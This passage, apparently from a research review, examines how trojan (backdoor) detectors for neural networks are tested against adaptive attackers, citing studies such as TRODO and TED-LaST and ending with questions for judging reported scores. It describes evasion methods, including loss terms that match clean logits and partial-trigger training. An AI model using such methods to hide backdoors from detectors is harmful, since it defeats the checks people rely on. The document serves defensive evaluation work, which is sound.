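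Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, gave their attacker the exact detection method. They studied trojans whose trigger is a whole category of unrelated images, such as pictures of fruit that a network classifies as "horse". In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and pays a company to train a network on data the authority supplies. The authority also trains its own clean and trojaned networks in the same way. It then measures how far the company's network is from the clean ones by comparing their logits on a set of images.

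They measure success with Youden's J, which is the detection rate on trojaned networks plus the pass rate on clean ones, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. With no adaptive attack, the method scored 1.00 on one photo dataset when it compared networks on ordinary test images, and 0.86 when it used "inverted" images. It generates these images from the suspect network so that they strongly activate a class without resembling that class's normal examples.

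The adaptive attacker starts from a clean network and trains the trojan with the loss

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{match}}$$

where $L_{\text{match}}$ keeps the logits on clean training images close to those of the original network. A smaller $\alpha$ hides the trojan better but makes it work less well. Berta and colleagues then tested a mixture of 25 clean and 25 trojaned networks, 15 of them made by this attack. The score was 0.48 with ordinary test images and 0.72 with inverted ones, or 37 and 43 correct decisions out of 50. The attack thus reversed the order of the two versions, and the developers recommend the inverted images partly for this reason. A self-run test can be useful in this way even if it doesn't establish how good the detector is.

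The 0.72 may still overstate how well the method works against an adaptive attacker. The authority's own collection included 50 trojans made by the same attack, so this was closer to the retraining game than to the fixed-detector game. The 15 adaptive networks came from the three weaker levels of hiding, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more. The attacker matched the clean network only on ordinary training images, although an attacker who knew the exact method could also have generated inverted images and matched it on those. Berta and colleagues noticed that the networks often assigned unfamiliar images in general to the trojaned class, not just images from the attacker's category. The evasive trojans of 2022 already used a loss to prevent this low specificity. Berta and colleagues call their attack a best effort and say that a better one may exist.

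A third example shows how hard these sections can be to interpret. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRODO, a detector that slightly alters unfamiliar images and measures how much more confident the network becomes. Its developers tested it on networks trained with either of two penalties meant to help trojans evade it. For trojans with a single target label, TRODO's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.3% and 87.1% respectively. For all-to-all trojans, it fell from 87.5% to 82.7% and 75.9%. The main text doesn't give these networks' attack success rates, so it doesn't show whether the trojans still worked. As printed, the second penalty also has the wrong sign, so minimising it would widen the gap between original and altered images that it was meant to close. This may only be a misprint, but a mistake in the attack itself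 would make the detector look better, and its developers would have little reason to look for it.

### "Adaptive" to what?

An attack can be called "adaptive" even if the attacker didn't train against the detector under test. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested TED-LaST, a detector that judges individual inputs rather than whole networks. It records how close an input stays, layer by layer, to other inputs with the same predicted label. TED-LaST can check inputs containing the trigger when they arrive, which a scanner of downloaded networks can't do, so scores from the two kinds of detector aren't comparable.

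The attacks alter the training data. The attacker gives some triggered images their correct labels, so that the network doesn't react too strongly to the trigger, and trains on only parts of the trigger, using the complete one after training. These changes made TED, the same team's earlier detector, less effective. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.4% against one such attack on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% against another on GTSRB. TED-LaST scored 93.7% and 98.0% against the same attacks.

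Mo and colleagues also combined the tricks with triggers that lead to several different labels. But none of their attacks includes a penalty on the quantities that TED-LaST measures. Because the attacks predate the detector, the experiment shows that a new detector can catch known trojans, but not what an attacker who had read about TED-LaST could do.

### How common these tests are

In the survey by Abad and colleagues, 58% of papers considered an adaptive attacker, including 67% of those at security conferences and 55% of those at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test against such attackers, but their own count contradicts this. The survey covers every kind of defence, including methods that remove trojans, so the share for detectors alone may differ.

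Counting tests doesn't show how hard the attackers tried. The rest of the survey suggests that many tests are narrow. Most papers used three datasets and between one and five attacks. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of over a million photographs. Only nine papers reported any measure of how stealthy their attacks were, which is also missing from the AMDET test.

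Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments. When they repeated one attack ten times under the same conditions, the share of triggered images that still activated the trojan after the defence varied widely for more than half of the defences. An adaptive test with one training run per setting could therefore give a good result by chance.

### Who runs the attack

Developers who test their own detector usually try one or two penalties with one training procedure. If the attack fails, they can't easily tell whether evasion is impossible or they chose a poor penalty. They also benefit from the failure, since a robust detector is easier to publish. This incentive can matter even when developers are honest, because they can stop testing after a failed attack but have to repair the detector or admit a weakness after a successful one.

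How much a pass should reassure a reader depends on how many weak detectors the test would have exposed. Suppose half of all new detectors can withstand a determined attacker, and a half-hearted test exposes 30% of the others. A detector that passes then has a 59% chance of being sound:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.7}\approx 0.59$$

If the test exposes 90% of the weak ones, the chance after a pass is 91%.

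Outsiders have a reason to keep trying when they are paid to win. MNTD's robust version mostly withstood its developers' own attack, whereas entrants competing for prizes in the Evasive Trojans Track reduced a retrained MNTD to chance. The conditions differed, so incentives can't explain the whole gap, but work on adversarial examples shows a similar pattern. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* presents working attacks on thirteen defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. For language models, TrojAI's organisers came closest to acting as outside attackers when they replaced the fixed outputs that detectors had been recovering, after which every detector scored near chance.

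Developers of rival detectors also run outside tests, but they benefit when other detectors score poorly. Yu and colleagues retested seven earlier detectors on 1,200 trojaned networks, without any adaptive attack. Neural Cleanse caught 45% of the trojaned networks. BARBIE, a detector from 2025, caught 88% but also flagged 59% of clean networks. They retuned several detection thresholds to be fair to the older methods, but a reader should still be as cautious about low scores reported by a competitor as about high scores reported by a detector's own developers.

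Self-run tests still have advantages. An open competition needs organisers, prize money and months of work, while a penalty on a named cue takes a few extra lines of code and perhaps a few hundred small networks. Other researchers can rerun the test, raise $\xi$ or substitute a better penalty. A detector's failure is also strong evidence, because a single working attack proves that evasion is possible, and developers have no motive to exaggerate their own detector's weakness. DFBScanner's 2.5% is therefore more convincing than AMDET's 97.14%.

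### What to ask of a reported score

These cases suggest a minimum that a paper should report before readers take its score as evidence of how well the detector works against an attacker who knows the detector.

1. **What did the attacker know, and who moved last?** An attack that predates the detector doesn't count as adaptive. If the defender trained or calibrated on examples of the attack, the score belongs to the retraining game, and a buyer with one downloaded network shouldn't expect to match it.
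2. **Did the trojans still work?** The paper should give the attack success rate and the clean accuracy of the same networks that the detector scanned.
3. **Did the attack suppress the cue?** The developers can measure it before and after. If it didn't move, the detector hasn't faced the attack that the section describes.
4. **Did they push until something broke?** The penalty should go up until the trojan fails or the detector does, and it should cover every condition that the detector checks, starting with the easiest to defeat.
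5. **How many clean networks did the detector flag?** Recall means little without this, as a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. An AUROC is better still, because it doesn't depend on one threshold.
6. **How many networks were there, and how many training runs?** With 75 networks and a recall near 97%, the standard error is about 2 points, so small differences between penalty strengths mean nothing.
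7. **Has anyone tried who would gain from breaking it?** Often the answer will be no, and then the developers' worst result is the best available estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. It is probably too high.

The same questions apply to scanners for language models, including the one Microsoft presented in February 2026. For DFBScanner, a buyer should replace the 97.17% figure with 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. There is no replacement figure for AMDET, because its developers stopped raising the penalty while both the trojan and the detector still worked.
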